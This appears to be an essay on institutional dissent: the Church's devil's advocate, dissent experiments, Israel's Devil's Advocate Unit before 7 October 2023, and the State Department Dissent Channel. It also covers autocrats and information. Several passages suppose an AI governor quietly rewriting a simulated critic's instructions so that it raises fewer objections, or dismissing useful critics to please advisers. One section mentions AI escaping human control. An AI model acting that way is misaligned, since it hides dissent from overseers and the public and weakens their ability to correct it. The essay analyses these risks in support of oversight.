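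In *Divinus Perfectionis Magister*, the law he issued on 25 January 1983, John Paul II noted that bishops had often asked for a simpler process. He kept the title of Promoter of the Faith but changed the job, and the law gives nobody in Rome the duty of arguing against the candidate. The Promoter now chairs the meeting of theologians, votes in it and writes the report on it. He also attends the later meeting of cardinals and bishops as an expert, without a vote. Officials called relators prepare the cases. Each works with a collaborator from outside the department to study the candidates assigned to him and write the report on their virtues or martyrdom.

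Writers disagree about whether the devil's advocate survived. Barro and McCleary, in *Protestant Competition is Good for Saints*, say that John Paul II eliminated the role. CNA (2024), a Catholic news agency, reports that the current Promoter, Monsignor Alberto Royo Mejía, has the same function as the old devil's advocate. The 1983 law fits neither account well. The Promoter still exists, and he and the theologians must examine any controversial theological questions, but he now chairs and votes in the kind of discussion in which he used to be one of the parties. Gray reports that, while the law was still a draft, some people noticed that an impartial evaluator cannot easily be the opponent as well.

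Unfavourable evidence can still reach Rome. A local official, the promoter of justice, may ask for particular witnesses, and the rules call especially for witnesses who oppose the candidate. The outside collaborator swears not to hide any gap or difficulty. But Gray concludes that it is no longer clear whose job it is to oppose the candidate. A relator who finds a damaging letter should include it in the report. Under the old rules, somebody also had to say why it was damaging, and could reply when the candidate's lawyer explained it away.

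### The rise in beatifications

Beatifications rose sharply under John Paul II, the pope who changed the office of devil's advocate. Barro and McCleary (2011), in *Saints Marching In, 1590-2009*, counted everyone beatified since 1590 except martyrs, for whom the Church has different requirements. Earlier popes beatified no more than about 2 people a year. John Paul II, pope from 1978 to 2005, beatified 12 a year, and Benedict XVI beatified 11 a year up to 2009. Together they beatified 371 of the 630 people counted. Barro and McCleary think the jump suggests "a marked diminution of standards".

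The dates only partly support attributing this to the missing opponent. Barro and McCleary also report that 285 of the 630 beatifications took place before 1983, 259 of them under popes before John Paul II. The other 26 took place in his first four years, when the old rules were still in force.

| Period | Beatifications (non-martyrs) | Approximate rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier popes, 1590–1978 | 259 | 0.7 |
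| John Paul II, before 1983 | 26 | 6 |
| John Paul II, from 1983 | 293 | 13 |
| Benedict XVI, to 2009 | 52 | 11 |

John Paul II was already beatifying people about three times as fast as any of his predecessors before he changed the law, and the rate then roughly doubled. We can't use the doubling to measure the effect of the office, because the Church also halved the number of miracles it required at the same time, from at least two to one for beatification and from two further miracles to one for canonization.

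It also cut the normal wait between a candidate's death and the petition to Rome from fifty years to five. This probably did less to raise the total. Before 1983, 13 per cent of the people beatified had been dead for less than fifty years, and from 1983 to 2009, 16 per cent had. Popes had sometimes ignored the old limit, and most of the people beatified after 1983 would have satisfied it.

These popes also wanted more saints. John Paul II liked to choose them from parts of the world that had few, and Barro and McCleary argue that since about 1900 the Church has used new saints to hold on to Catholics where Protestant churches are growing. Holding constant the number of Catholics in each region and other factors, they estimate that John Paul II beatified seven times as many people as earlier popes would have, and Benedict XVI four times as many. But the estimate for John Paul II covers everything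 that set his papacy apart, including his own wishes and the easier miracle rule as well as the change in the Promoter's job.

John Paul II's taste for new saints probably doesn't fully explain the pace of beatifications, since it continued after his death. Pope Francis beatified about 9 people a year from 2013 to 2016. Three popes with different backgrounds reached similar rates under the same rules, which suggests that either the rules or a lasting Vatican policy mattered, but we can't tell which from these data. A better test would compare candidates who faced an opponent with similar candidates who did not, under the same pope and the same miracle rule, but the Church never ran its procedures that way.

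More beatifications need not mean more mistakes. The old procedure may also have erred, by turning away deserving candidates or exhausting their supporters' money and patience.

The reform is better evidence that an appointed critic is insecure. The pope chose the Promoter and could rewrite the Promoter's duties in a document that took effect the same day. John Paul II had respectable reasons for doing so, but a pope who merely found the objections inconvenient would have had the same power. A British prime minister has no such power over the Leader of the Opposition.

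### Assigned and sincere dissent in experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can change the critic and keep everything else the same. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues published two such experiments in 2001, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* and *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*. Small groups discussed a problem on which most members agreed, while one person argued for the other side. Some groups thought this person was sincere. Others knew that the experimenters had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate.

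Nemeth's team examined participants' thoughts about the problem and the number and quality of their solutions. People who faced a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions. Role-play could even strengthen the original view, since people who listened to a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting their initial position. Perhaps they felt that they had considered the other side and could stop worrying about it.

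The researchers also varied what the group knew about the devil's advocate's own opinion. Some groups knew she agreed with the case she was making, some knew she disagreed, and some didn't know her view. The sincere dissenter did better than the devil's advocate in all three conditions.

One reason may be that a sincere objection is evidence in itself. Suppose a minister is 80 per cent confident in a plan, and one of his advisers objects to 10 per cent of good plans and 60 per cent of bad ones. If she objects, his confidence should fall to 40 per cent (0.08 divided by the sum of 0.08 and 0.12) before he has heard her reasons. If a devil's advocate objects to every plan, the objection itself should not change the minister's confidence, and only the arguments can. The Promoter's objections were more informative to the cardinals because he was free to say he had none, as he did in Borromeo's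 case.

This cannot be the full explanation, because the devil's advocate was less effective even when the group knew she believed what she was saying. But she had spoken because the experimenters told her to, whereas a sincere dissenter chooses to annoy her colleagues, and they may take that as a sign of how strongly she holds her view.

Assigned critics look more useful in research on business decisions, which mostly concerns two techniques. In devil's advocacy, somebody attacks a plan without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, which Richard Mason proposed for corporate planning in 1969, somebody builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the decision-makers debate the two. In a 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation that nobody had criticized. Dialectical inquiry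 did not show the same clear advantage.

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. Groups that used either technique made better recommendations and examined their assumptions better than the consensus groups did. Dialectical inquiry brought better assumptions to light than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were more willing to keep working together. An AI governor that aimed to satisfy its advisers would therefore have a reason to dismiss a critic who had improved their plans.

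Schwenk's result and Nemeth's are compatible because Schwenk compared assigned critics with no critics, while Nemeth compared them with sincere ones. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey included all three situations in a 2002 experiment on how groups choose what to read before a decision. Groups whose members already agreed preferred articles that supported their view. Real disagreement among members reduced this bias more than an appointed devil's advocate did. An organization with sincere dissenters would therefore do better to protect them than to replace them with role-players, but one in which everyone agrees may still gain from appointing a critic.

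These experiments may underrate a professional devil's advocate. A participant given the role for one session has no time to investigate and can argue only from the material provided. The Promoter had deputies, sealed questions and the original records, and some modern organizations give the role to full-time staff, such as Israel's military intelligence, with its Devil's Advocate Unit. On the other hand, a single session cannot show what happens after ten years, when everybody knows that the critic always objects. The experiments also measured ideas and the quality of plans, but seldom whether a real decision turned out well.

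### AI critics

An AI system can play devil's advocate without the social risks a person would face. A 2026 experiment with 96 people in 24 groups tested two ways of doing this. The atmosphere in the group improved when the AI offered its own counterarguments, but when it relayed a junior member's dissent, that member felt less safe.

The second result may be due to the group's small size, which could have made the junior member worry that the others would recognize her objection. Once the AI had delivered it, she also could not soften it or take it back. A dissent channel that passes complaints through a machine is therefore safe only if the senior members cannot work out who complained, or cannot punish her if they do.

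The first result is encouraging, but a more pleasant meeting doesn't necessarily produce a better decision. Schweiger and his colleagues found that the groups with the best atmosphere made worse recommendations. People may tolerate an AI's counterargument partly because nobody in the room supports it, and Nemeth's findings suggest that such arguments are easier to set aside.

Another 2026 test built the critic into the system doing the work. An administrative AI with a challenge step made no silent errors (mistakes that go through without a warning), while the two baseline systems made 5 and 6. The numbers are small. If the challenge step made no difference, and each error were equally likely to come from that AI or the first baseline, all five would still come from the baseline about one time in 32. The result is still encouraging, because without a warning an official has no reason to look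 for a mistake.

However, a tester has to know the right answers to count silent errors, and a governor deciding on a new policy doesn't know them. Its challenge step can compare the decision with the rules and records the system already holds, but it will miss a mistake in those records unless something else in the system contradicts them.

### Critics that a governor appoints or simulates

In the earlier example of the city that makes tenants re-register in person for rent support, the AI governor could appoint a human critic, or simulate one, to attack the rule. The critic might notice that payments stop unusually often for tenants who have jobs, or that the city's offices close before most shifts end. A critic with a duty to object and access to the files is more likely to find such problems than an official who has to defend the rule. Schwenk's results suggest that such a critic is worth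 having if the alternative is no criticism.

A simulated critic could not report what the files leave out. Suppose a tenant's foreman has begun to dismiss people who ask for a morning off. The tenant knows this, but a simulated tenant would at best guess it, and the governor could not tell from the simulation whether the guess was true. Running the simulation a thousand times would give the governor more arguments from the same information. A human critic could ask the tenants, as the local promoters questioned witnesses, but then the governor would be learning from people it did not appoint, and they would have to feel safe enough to answer.

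An appointed critic also tends to work on the question the governor has set. The Promoter's job was to argue about whether a candidate was holy enough, not whether the Church should keep making saints. A critic told to find flaws in the governor's plan for lowering rents has less reason to question that aim than the families the plan would drive out.

Those families will also keep objecting after the governor refuses them. A simulated critic stops when the governor stops running it, and it cannot vote, sue or go to a newspaper. If the governor scores better when fewer objections remain unanswered, it also has a control incentive to make its critic easier to satisfy. John Paul II had to publish a law to change his critic's job, and anyone could read it and complain. An AI governor could change a simulated critic's instructions without telling anyone, and people outside would see only that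 the critic now had fewer objections.

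## Critics inside the hierarchy in Israel's army and the US State Department

Under the Catholic Church's old rules, a candidate for sainthood could not advance until most of the experts thought the devil's advocate's objections had been answered. Armies and foreign ministries also allow dissent, but they seldom give dissenters that much power. Israel's military intelligence set up a unit of professional objectors after a disastrous surprise attack in 1973. The head of that unit warned of trouble from Gaza four times in the weeks before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. US State Department staff have had a formal right to object to policy in writing since 1971. In both institutions, objections reached top leaders, who mostly carried on as before.

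### Red teams and Israel's Devil's Advocate Unit

Red teams attack their own organization's plans or assumptions to find weaknesses. The name dates from the Cold War, when red meant the Soviet side, according to *פרקליט השטן* ("Devil's Advocate"), an article from the Israeli army's press. In the narrow sense, a red team plays the enemy. Its members study what the enemy has said and done, then reason from the enemy's aims instead of their own.

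*Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) describes several related techniques. In a "What If?" exercise, analysts suppose that a surprise has already happened and work backwards to the signs that would have preceded it. In a war game, they play out a plan to see whether it could succeed. A devil's advocate looks for weak assumptions behind the analysts' conclusion and builds a case for a different conclusion.

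Israel took up the idea after an intelligence failure that more information would not have prevented. In the early 1970s, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not try to retake the Sinai Peninsula until it had enough air power, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis call this belief the *conceptzia*, or concept. On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked together. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, concluded that the analysts had ample warning but disregarded it until the morning of the attack because it did not fit the concept. They had reasoned that Egypt would not start a war it could not win, but Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, was trying to force Israel to negotiate, which did not require a victory.

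Hanauer and Connell say the commission recommended a devil's advocate. The unit that does this is called Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely." The army also told its regional commands to produce their own analyses, which would compete with those of military intelligence.

Kuperwasser, who ran the research division whose work the unit criticized, describes the unit in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Its officers, who were experienced and respected by the analysts, wrote papers against the division's assessments and sent them directly to the director of military intelligence and all the major decision-makers. They also wrote about sudden changes for the worse that the rest of the defence establishment thought unlikely.

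Ordinary analysts could write a "different opinion" memo disagreeing with their own department, but they seldom did. Kuperwasser suggests this may be because the official assessment already included their views. Analysts may also have doubted his assurance that senior officers did not hold such memos against the people who wrote them.

The unit could therefore investigate, write and circulate its views. But Kuperwasser doesn't mention anyone being required to respond, so in that respect the unit was weaker than the Church's devil's advocate.

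The unit's influence also depended heavily on the head of military intelligence. In INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, Kobi Michael reviews a 2023 history of the unit by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, who had access to its internal documents. They found that the unit was more effective when the head of military intelligence trusted the unit's head. Tamir Hayman, who once held the military intelligence post, turned the unit into a civilian body. Hanauer and Connell report that it had shrunk to one civilian employee and a few reservists, which they consider too few to test assessments of all the threats Israel faces.

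### Four warnings in September 2023

On 21 September 2023 the head of the unit sent decision-makers in the army and the government a paper disputing the accepted view that Hamas wanted to keep Gaza quiet. On 26 September he sent another paper and made the same case in a speech at military intelligence's annual strategic assessment meeting. The next day he repeated it at a weekly debate attended by the head of military intelligence. Ten days later Hamas fighters broke through the border, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

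This sequence comes from a letter he wrote on 3 December 2023. Channel 12 reported the letter, and The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarizes it. He had an obvious interest in showing he had been right, but he gave exact dates and said the papers went to everyone who mattered, so his superiors could easily have checked.

He had argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because the strategic situation was turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was showing signs of recovery. In this argument he addressed Hamas's motive, but did not predict when it would attack or that thousands of fighters would come.

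Other people had the evidence that Hamas was preparing an invasion. The army had obtained a Hamas plan to overrun border posts and nearby communities, and called it Jericho Wall. Women soldiers who watched the Gaza border on cameras reported that people were studying the fence with maps, first once or twice a week and eventually almost constantly. Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, wrote a report on an exercise in which Hamas raided a mock army post. *Israeli Intelligence Misses Again* (Harding, 2024) says the exercise included a plan to take 200 to 250 hostages.

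A sergeant in Unit 8200, known publicly as V., compared the exercises with the plan and warned senior officers that Hamas was practising it. A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." One commander threatened a border observer with a court-martial if she kept talking about such "nonsense".

V. and the observers were sincere dissenters with good evidence, but their warnings had to go through their own commanders. The head of the Devil's Advocate Unit could write to the whole leadership, but the argument he recalled in his letter did not use their evidence. Together they could have shown that Hamas had a reason to attack, a detailed plan and fighters rehearsing it. Nobody seems to have put this case to the army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi. He did not even know about Jericho Wall, according to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*.

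### What the inquiries found

The army published a summary of its investigation in February 2025. The investigation's central finding was that commanders had wrongly assumed that Hamas "was neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war" (English version, quoted in NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack*, 2025). Planners had allowed for a ground attack at up to eight points on the border, but Hamas used more than 60 routes (Sasipornkarn, *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack*, 2025).

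Officers assumed almost until the attack that Hamas wanted to avoid war. Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that, according to army investigators, officers explained away five separate signs that evening and night, including the activation of dozens of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza. Aides woke Halevi at 3.30 a.m., about three hours before the attack, and he ordered military intelligence to review its information again, this time questioning that assumption. Hanauer and Connell call this the first known request from a senior leader for an alternative analysis of Gaza.

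A committee of experts under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, then reviewed 25 of the army's internal investigations and interviewed about 80 officials. According to Israel National News, the committee concluded that units already had high-quality information that should have led to an alert, so the surprise did not come from a lack of intelligence. The committee blamed, among other things, the army's mistaken picture of Hamas, its failure to deal with the Jericho Wall plan and a flawed organizational culture. It also found that the army had still not adequately investigated how it handled its intelligence reports over the years.

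According to the Center for Israel Education (2025), the army's own findings included a lack of critical internal review, which is strange for an army with a Devil's Advocate Unit. Turgeman's committee did not examine dealings between the army and politicians, so its work cannot establish which ministers read the September papers or what they thought of them.

### Why the warnings changed nothing

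People tend to discount a critic whose job is to object, as in the experiments on assigned dissent, and this can get worse over time. The unit's historians write that its purpose was to "shock, upset, shake, and destabilize", and that this damaged its working relations with the researchers. They recommend mixing confrontation with dialogue so that analysts do not take criticism personally.

But senior officers also dismissed V. and the border observers, whom nobody had assigned to disagree. Hanauer and Connell suggest that their rank and sex counted against them. The only thing all the failed warnings had in common was that they contradicted what the leadership believed, so I doubt that the unit's reputation for objecting was the main problem, though it can't have helped.

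The lack of any duty to respond probably mattered more. The head of military intelligence could listen to the argument on 27 September and move on without writing down why he disagreed or what evidence would change his mind. Wagner (2024), in *Israel's Intelligence Failure Prior to 7 October 2023*, proposes a rule that would have made this harder. Anyone who discounts a warning should have to show how they ruled out the competing explanation, what would happen if they were wrong, and when they would revisit the question.

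A unit of this kind can also reassure leaders that someone has already questioned their assumptions. Critics wanted to move responsibility for national intelligence out of the army because they feared that military culture stifled disagreement. In his paper, Kuperwasser argued against this larger reform by saying that the directorate had tools for promoting diverse views, including the devil's advocate office. I know of no direct evidence that commanders felt reassured in 2023, but a leader who has sat through a weekly debate with an official critic could easily believe that he has tested his assumptions.

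Hanauer and Connell doubt that a bigger unit would have helped, because the leaders were "unwilling to be persuaded". Small signs suggest that this is too strong. Amit Saar, the head of the research division, said he had drafted an urgent letter to the prime minister shortly before the attack, warning that Iran, Hamas and Hezbollah all saw Israel's political divisions as an opportunity. He had planned to send it after the holiday on which Hamas attacked.

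### Would the unit look as good without hindsight?

The unit's four warnings look impressive now because we know what happened next. A unit that regularly writes about unlikely disasters will eventually describe one that occurs, and it must also have raised false alarms. Outsiders cannot count them because the unit's papers are mostly secret. Its historians avoid the question of its record by arguing that the unit succeeds when it makes researchers compete over how to interpret the evidence, even if its own view turns out to be wrong. That is a reasonable standard for a devil's advocate, but it makes failure very hard to prove.

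The objection is a good reason not to mobilize an army whenever the unit predicts a war, but a much weaker reason to do nothing. Suppose the unit warns of an attack 20 times in ten years and is right once. Calling up the reserves each time would be ruinous, but if a team of analysts spent a week investigating each warning, that would take 20 weeks over the decade. In September 2023, a team given a week could have asked whether anyone had seen Hamas practising for an attack, and found the reports from V. and the observers.

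Even a small precaution might have saved many lives. Meir Ohayon, who commanded one of the first battalions to respond, said that with one hour's warning he would have closed the approach roads and had all his fighters outside and equipped. According to Harding, officials later defended themselves by saying nobody had warned them of an imminent planned invasion. She calls this an impossibly high standard for any intelligence service. Such a standard would also excuse leaders from acting on almost any warning.

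American intelligence managers had considered these problems 50 years earlier. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes how William Colby, the head of the CIA, wanted an automatic challenge to consensus after the United States also failed to predict the 1973 war. His staff interviewed senior managers and found them mostly opposed. One asked what anybody could do with a devil's advocate's conclusion, apart from asking policymakers to worry about it. The staff noted that managers generally preferred the versions of the idea "least likely to have a real impact", and Colby's initiative produced no formal body. The CIA created one, the Red Cell, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

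### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department gives staff who already disagree with a policy a way to object. In April 1970, when President Nixon announced the invasion of Cambodia, 20 diplomats sent the Secretary of State a letter condemning it, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2011). Nixon telephoned a senior official in the middle of the night and demanded that he fire the signers at once. The department kept them, although The Foreign Service Journal (2023) describes intense pressure to silence them. In February 1971, the department gave its officers the right to submit a dissenting statement "without fear of pressure or penalty".

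This right grew into the Dissent Channel. The State Department's rules, set out in *Dissent Channel* (1998), allow American employees to use it to challenge substantive policy, entitle them to "serious, high-level review and response", and forbid reprisals. The Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary's in-house advisers, handles the messages. It should acknowledge each one within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days.

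Diplomats rarely use the channel. The Foreign Service Journal reports an average of almost nine messages a year, with a record of 33 in 1977. Some of the complaints are narrow and practical. *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (Bird, 1984) describes an officer in Geneva who objected that a rule requiring the United States to oppose every new spending item by any UN organization was often counterproductive. Three recent messages attracted far more attention because the press learned about them.

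| Message | Signers | What they wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, June 2016 | 51 | Limited military strikes on the Syrian government, to push it towards negotiations | President Obama kept his policy |
| Travel ban, January 2017 | About 1,000 | An end to the ban on visitors from seven mainly Muslim countries | The White House defended the ban, and courts blocked it |
| Kabul, July 2021 | 23 | A faster evacuation of Afghans who had helped the United States | The Secretary of State said he read it and replied, and Kabul fell a month later |

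The number of signatures made little difference. About a thousand people objected to the travel ban, and the president's press secretary said they should "get with the program" or go. The administration narrowed the ban later, after losing in court. Nobody can say whether the Syria message would have corrected a mistake, because the United States did not carry out the strikes the signers wanted.

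The Kabul message is the best test of whether the channel catches errors. The signers worked at the embassy, knew things that Washington might not, and made a practical request with a deadline. They warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left at the end of August. It collapsed on 15 August, so even the dissenters were too optimistic. The White House announced evacuation flights on 14 July, the day after they sent the message, which is too soon for the message to deserve much of the credit. The normal deadline for a reply, thirty working days, would have fallen on 24 August, nine days after the Taliban entered Kabul.

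The Foreign Service Journal argues that strong dissents have influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later, even when the dissents did not change policy at the time. This is plausible, and historians might be able to test it using the declassified messages. But such delayed influence does little for people the original policy harmed.

### Retaliation against internal critics

The ban on reprisals protects dissenters only if it is enforced. In 2020 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reviewed the dissent channels of six federal agencies in *Stifling Dissent*. Many employees told its investigators that the channels were a waste of time and that they feared retaliation. Some said they had suffered it, while others had used a channel without trouble. The investigators found few public cases in which a dissent had changed a policy. People who had bad experiences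 may have been more willing to talk, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common retaliation is, but fear of it is enough to keep an employee quiet even if it is rare.

The State Department's channel has survived on paper. The April 2026 edition of the department's manual still tells staff that they may use the channel without fear (State Department, *Post Organization*, 2026). Messages sent through it are also exempt from the review that employees' public statements must pass.

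The people who might use the channel have less reason to trust that promise. When Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a reorganization in 2025, he complained of "radical ideologues" in the department whose agendas were often "at odds with those of the President". In October 2026, nine current and former employees told the Washington Sun that the department was forcing out its most senior diplomats and promoting staff it saw as more loyal (Raw Story, *Ex-diplomats warn of looming crisis*, 2026). Those sources may have grievances. If they are right, though, the department can discourage dissent without punishing anyone for a particular message, because officers who want promotions can see which colleagues get them.

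AI companies face the same problem with their own critics. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers reject that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was his job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement. Outsiders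 can't yet tell which account is right. In either case, colleagues may keep quiet because they can't tell which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired.

### Channels that report and channels that resolve

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how the US government should treat internal critics if it took over the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. She distinguishes two kinds of dissent channel. A reporting channel makes sure leaders know about a disagreement but hardly obliges them to act on it. A resolution channel puts the disagreement through a process meant to settle it. She recommends a resolution channel for the AI project.

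Her model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for handling objections, such as an engineer's concern that colleagues have overlooked a safety fault in a power plant. A three-person panel reviews the objection, ideally with members who know the technical subject and work outside the engineer's chain of command. The engineer can appeal if the panel's answer seems inadequate. In the AI project, a representative could also argue the case to keep the objector anonymous.

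By this standard, Israel's unit had only a reporting channel. The Dissent Channel goes slightly further because it promises employees a written reply, but it doesn't guarantee a decision, and the leaders whose policy they criticize are still responsible for the reply. The State Department has a stricter rule for disputes between its offices. If two offices cannot agree on a proposal, they must take it to a superior, who must see the dissenting office's memorandum before deciding.

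Resolution channels work better when experts can check the answer, as engineers often can when they disagree about whether a valve will fail. No panel of experts could have settled whether the United States should bomb Syria, because the disagreement was partly about what risks were worth taking. The warnings about Gaza could have been partly checked. A panel could not have known what Hamas's leaders intended, but it could have tested whether the Jericho Wall plan was feasible and whether the exercises matched it. It would still have needed members who did not already share the army's assumption, and in 2023 there were few such people near the top.

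Hastings-Woodhouse would also let critics act before anybody agrees with them. A junior member of the technical staff who saw signs of extreme danger could halt the training of an AI model through a designated contact, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Similarly, anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. Her proposal could lead to sabotage or needless stoppages, but she accepts some of this risk because she thinks it is hard to rule out that an AI could escape human control within hours or even minutes. She thinks requiring senior approval for pauses of more than an hour would reduce the risk of sabotage. Under a similar rule, a border observer might have put nearby units on alert for a few hours without first persuading an officer who thought she was talking nonsense.

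An AI governor could obey a rule like the State Department's, that objectors must get an answer, without ever changing a policy. It could send each of them a courteous and detailed reply within a minute. When officials have to write the reply, somebody must spend time on the objection and may come to see its merits. A reply from an AI governor would therefore be much weaker evidence that the objection could have changed the policy. Objectors would have better evidence if a panel that the governor had not chosen sometimes ruled in their favour.

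## Why autocrats allow some criticism

An autocrat is the nearest human equivalent of a governor with no rival. He doesn't expect to end up in opposition, so he has no reason to protect critics in case he becomes one, and nobody above him can make him answer them. Many autocrats still tolerate some criticism, and a few seek it out.

### What frightened people tell a ruler

Wintrobe (1998) argues in *The Dictator's Dilemma* that when a dictator commands applause, he can't tell from it whether anyone likes him. The book illustrates this with Suetonius's story about the Roman emperor Nero, who was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Greek cities that held music contests began sending him all the prizes, and he concluded that only the Greeks really knew how to listen.

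Popper's benevolent dictator heard too few complaints to correct his policies. In the *dictator's dilemma*, the same silence also threatens the ruler's hold on power. The more people fear him, the less he knows about what they think, and the more reason he has to feel insecure. If he responds with more repression, he learns even less. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a crowd from a balcony in Bucharest, apparently expecting the usual cheers. The crowd jeered, and he was executed four days later.

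In *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) model the idea as a game between a ruler and an opposition. Neither knows whether the ruler is popular, but both see a public signal, such as a cheering crowd. The ruler then decides whether to call out his security forces, which has a downside for him but guarantees his survival. The opposition decides whether to challenge him, and wins only if he is unpopular and has not called out the forces. Repression reduces the downside of calling them out, and it makes people cheer a ruler they dislike.

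Suppose both sides think there is a 40 per cent chance that the ruler is popular, and popular rulers always get cheers. In a mild regime, where an unpopular ruler gets cheers only 10 per cent of the time, cheering raises the estimated chance that the ruler is popular to 87 per cent (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1)). In a harsh regime, where an unpopular ruler gets cheers 90 per cent of the time, cheering raises it only to 43 per cent.

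The mildest regimes in the model face no dilemma, because the opposition believes the cheers for the ruler are sincere and stays home. In some moderately repressive regimes, the ruler gambles that the cheers are sincere while the opposition gambles that they are not, and sometimes the ruler loses, as Ceaușescu did. In very repressive regimes, nobody believes the cheers, but the ruler has so little to lose by using his forces that he calls them out anyway.

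That last result weakens the hope that a ruler's need for information will protect his critics. Not knowing who supports him endangers a ruler only if he finds repression difficult. An AI governor that could easily police a population would lose little by not knowing whether people wanted it gone. It might still need to know whether its policies worked, and even a ruler safe from revolt can be badly wrong about that.

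### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize China rapidly and merge its farms into huge communes. Local officials competed to report record harvests because their superiors rewarded high figures and treated doubt as disloyalty. The government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, but the official figure is now about 200 million. The state based its procurement quotas, the amounts of grain that peasants had to hand over, partly on these reports, so it demanded a share of grain that did not exist. The economist Amartya Sen, who argues that a free press and elections prevent famines, notes that the government at one point believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did.

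Mao had, however, heard about hunger and false reporting by early 1959 and had told officials to be more moderate, as the political scientist Thomas Bernstein shows in a 2006 article on the famine. When the leaders met at Lushan that July, they expected to go on correcting the campaign's excesses. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, had toured the countryside and doubted the harvest figures. He wrote Mao a private letter that praised the campaign's achievements and then criticized its exaggerations.

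Mao circulated the letter to the meeting and accused Peng of leading a group plotting against the Party. Peng lost his post, and a new campaign against "right opportunists" gave every official another reason to report good news. The 1959 harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes, but the state took about 67 million, more than the year before. It sold some of this back to villages but also exported about 4 million tonnes of grain that year. Most estimates of deaths from the famine lie between 15 and 45 million.

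The dictator's dilemma explains the false harvest reports better than it explains Lushan, where Peng told the truth to Mao, who could act on it. Peng was a marshal with a following in the army, and Mao treated his letter as a bid for power. Mao would probably never have read the same letter from a village clerk, who would have threatened nobody.

In January 1962 Mao told a conference of about 7,000 officials that without democracy, leaders could not understand what was happening below them. He meant discussion inside the Party. Peng Dehuai, who had been dismissed as defense minister in 1959 after criticizing the Great Leap Forward, remained in disgrace.

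### Using the press to watch officials

The false figures Mao received came from his own officials, so a ruler in his position might want informants who do not work for those officials. In 2009 the economists Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin published a model of when a dictator would use journalists for this. In the model, the bureaucrats who carry out the dictator's policies work hard only if he can reward success, so he needs to know how the policies turned out. He can ask his secret police, but they may collude with the bureaucrats. Or he can let the media report freely, but then citizens also learn about his failures and may revolt.

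In the model, a dictator with plenty of oil silences the media because he receives an income however badly his bureaucrats perform. One who depends on a productive economy allows the media more freedom. Using data that followed many countries over time, the three economists found less media freedom where there was more oil, especially outside democracies. This does not prove that the need to monitor bureaucrats is the reason, because an oil-rich dictator can also afford more censors, which would produce the same pattern. If it is the reason, an AI governor that ran its offices with software and did not depend on human workers for its score would resemble the dictator with oil.

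Peter Lorentzen, a political scientist, models how much bad news a ruler should allow. An early draft of the model, *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* (2009), has three kinds of player. The central government decides how many negative stories the press may print and how severely to punish officials the press exposes. Local officials decide whether to be corrupt. Communities then decide whether to revolt, based on their own circumstances and the total amount of bad news. A revolt is more likely to succeed if more communities join it.

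An example with invented numbers shows how partial censorship works. A country has 100 towns, of which 10 are unhappy in a good year, 30 in a middling year and 60 in a bad year. 50 per cent of years are good, 40 per cent are middling and 10 per cent are bad. An unhappy town revolts if it expects more than 50 towns to join in. If the press prints a story about every unhappy town, there will be a revolt in every bad year.

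Now suppose the government stops the press after 30 stories. People who read 30 stories can't tell whether the year is middling or bad. Those in an unhappy town will put the chance of a bad year at one in three, so on average they expect 40 unhappy towns and stay quiet. The government still hears about every unhappy town in nine years out of ten. In the tenth, it stays safe but doesn't learn how bad things are, because it has stopped the remaining stories.

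Lorentzen (2014) concludes in *China's Strategic Censorship* that under some conditions a regime does best by permitting investigative reporting on low-level officials and adjusting the amount to suit the level of social tension. Banning such reporting leaves corruption unchecked, while complete freedom is too risky for rulers with a lot to lose. He also finds that a regime may give the press less freedom when more information escapes its control, for instance through the internet.

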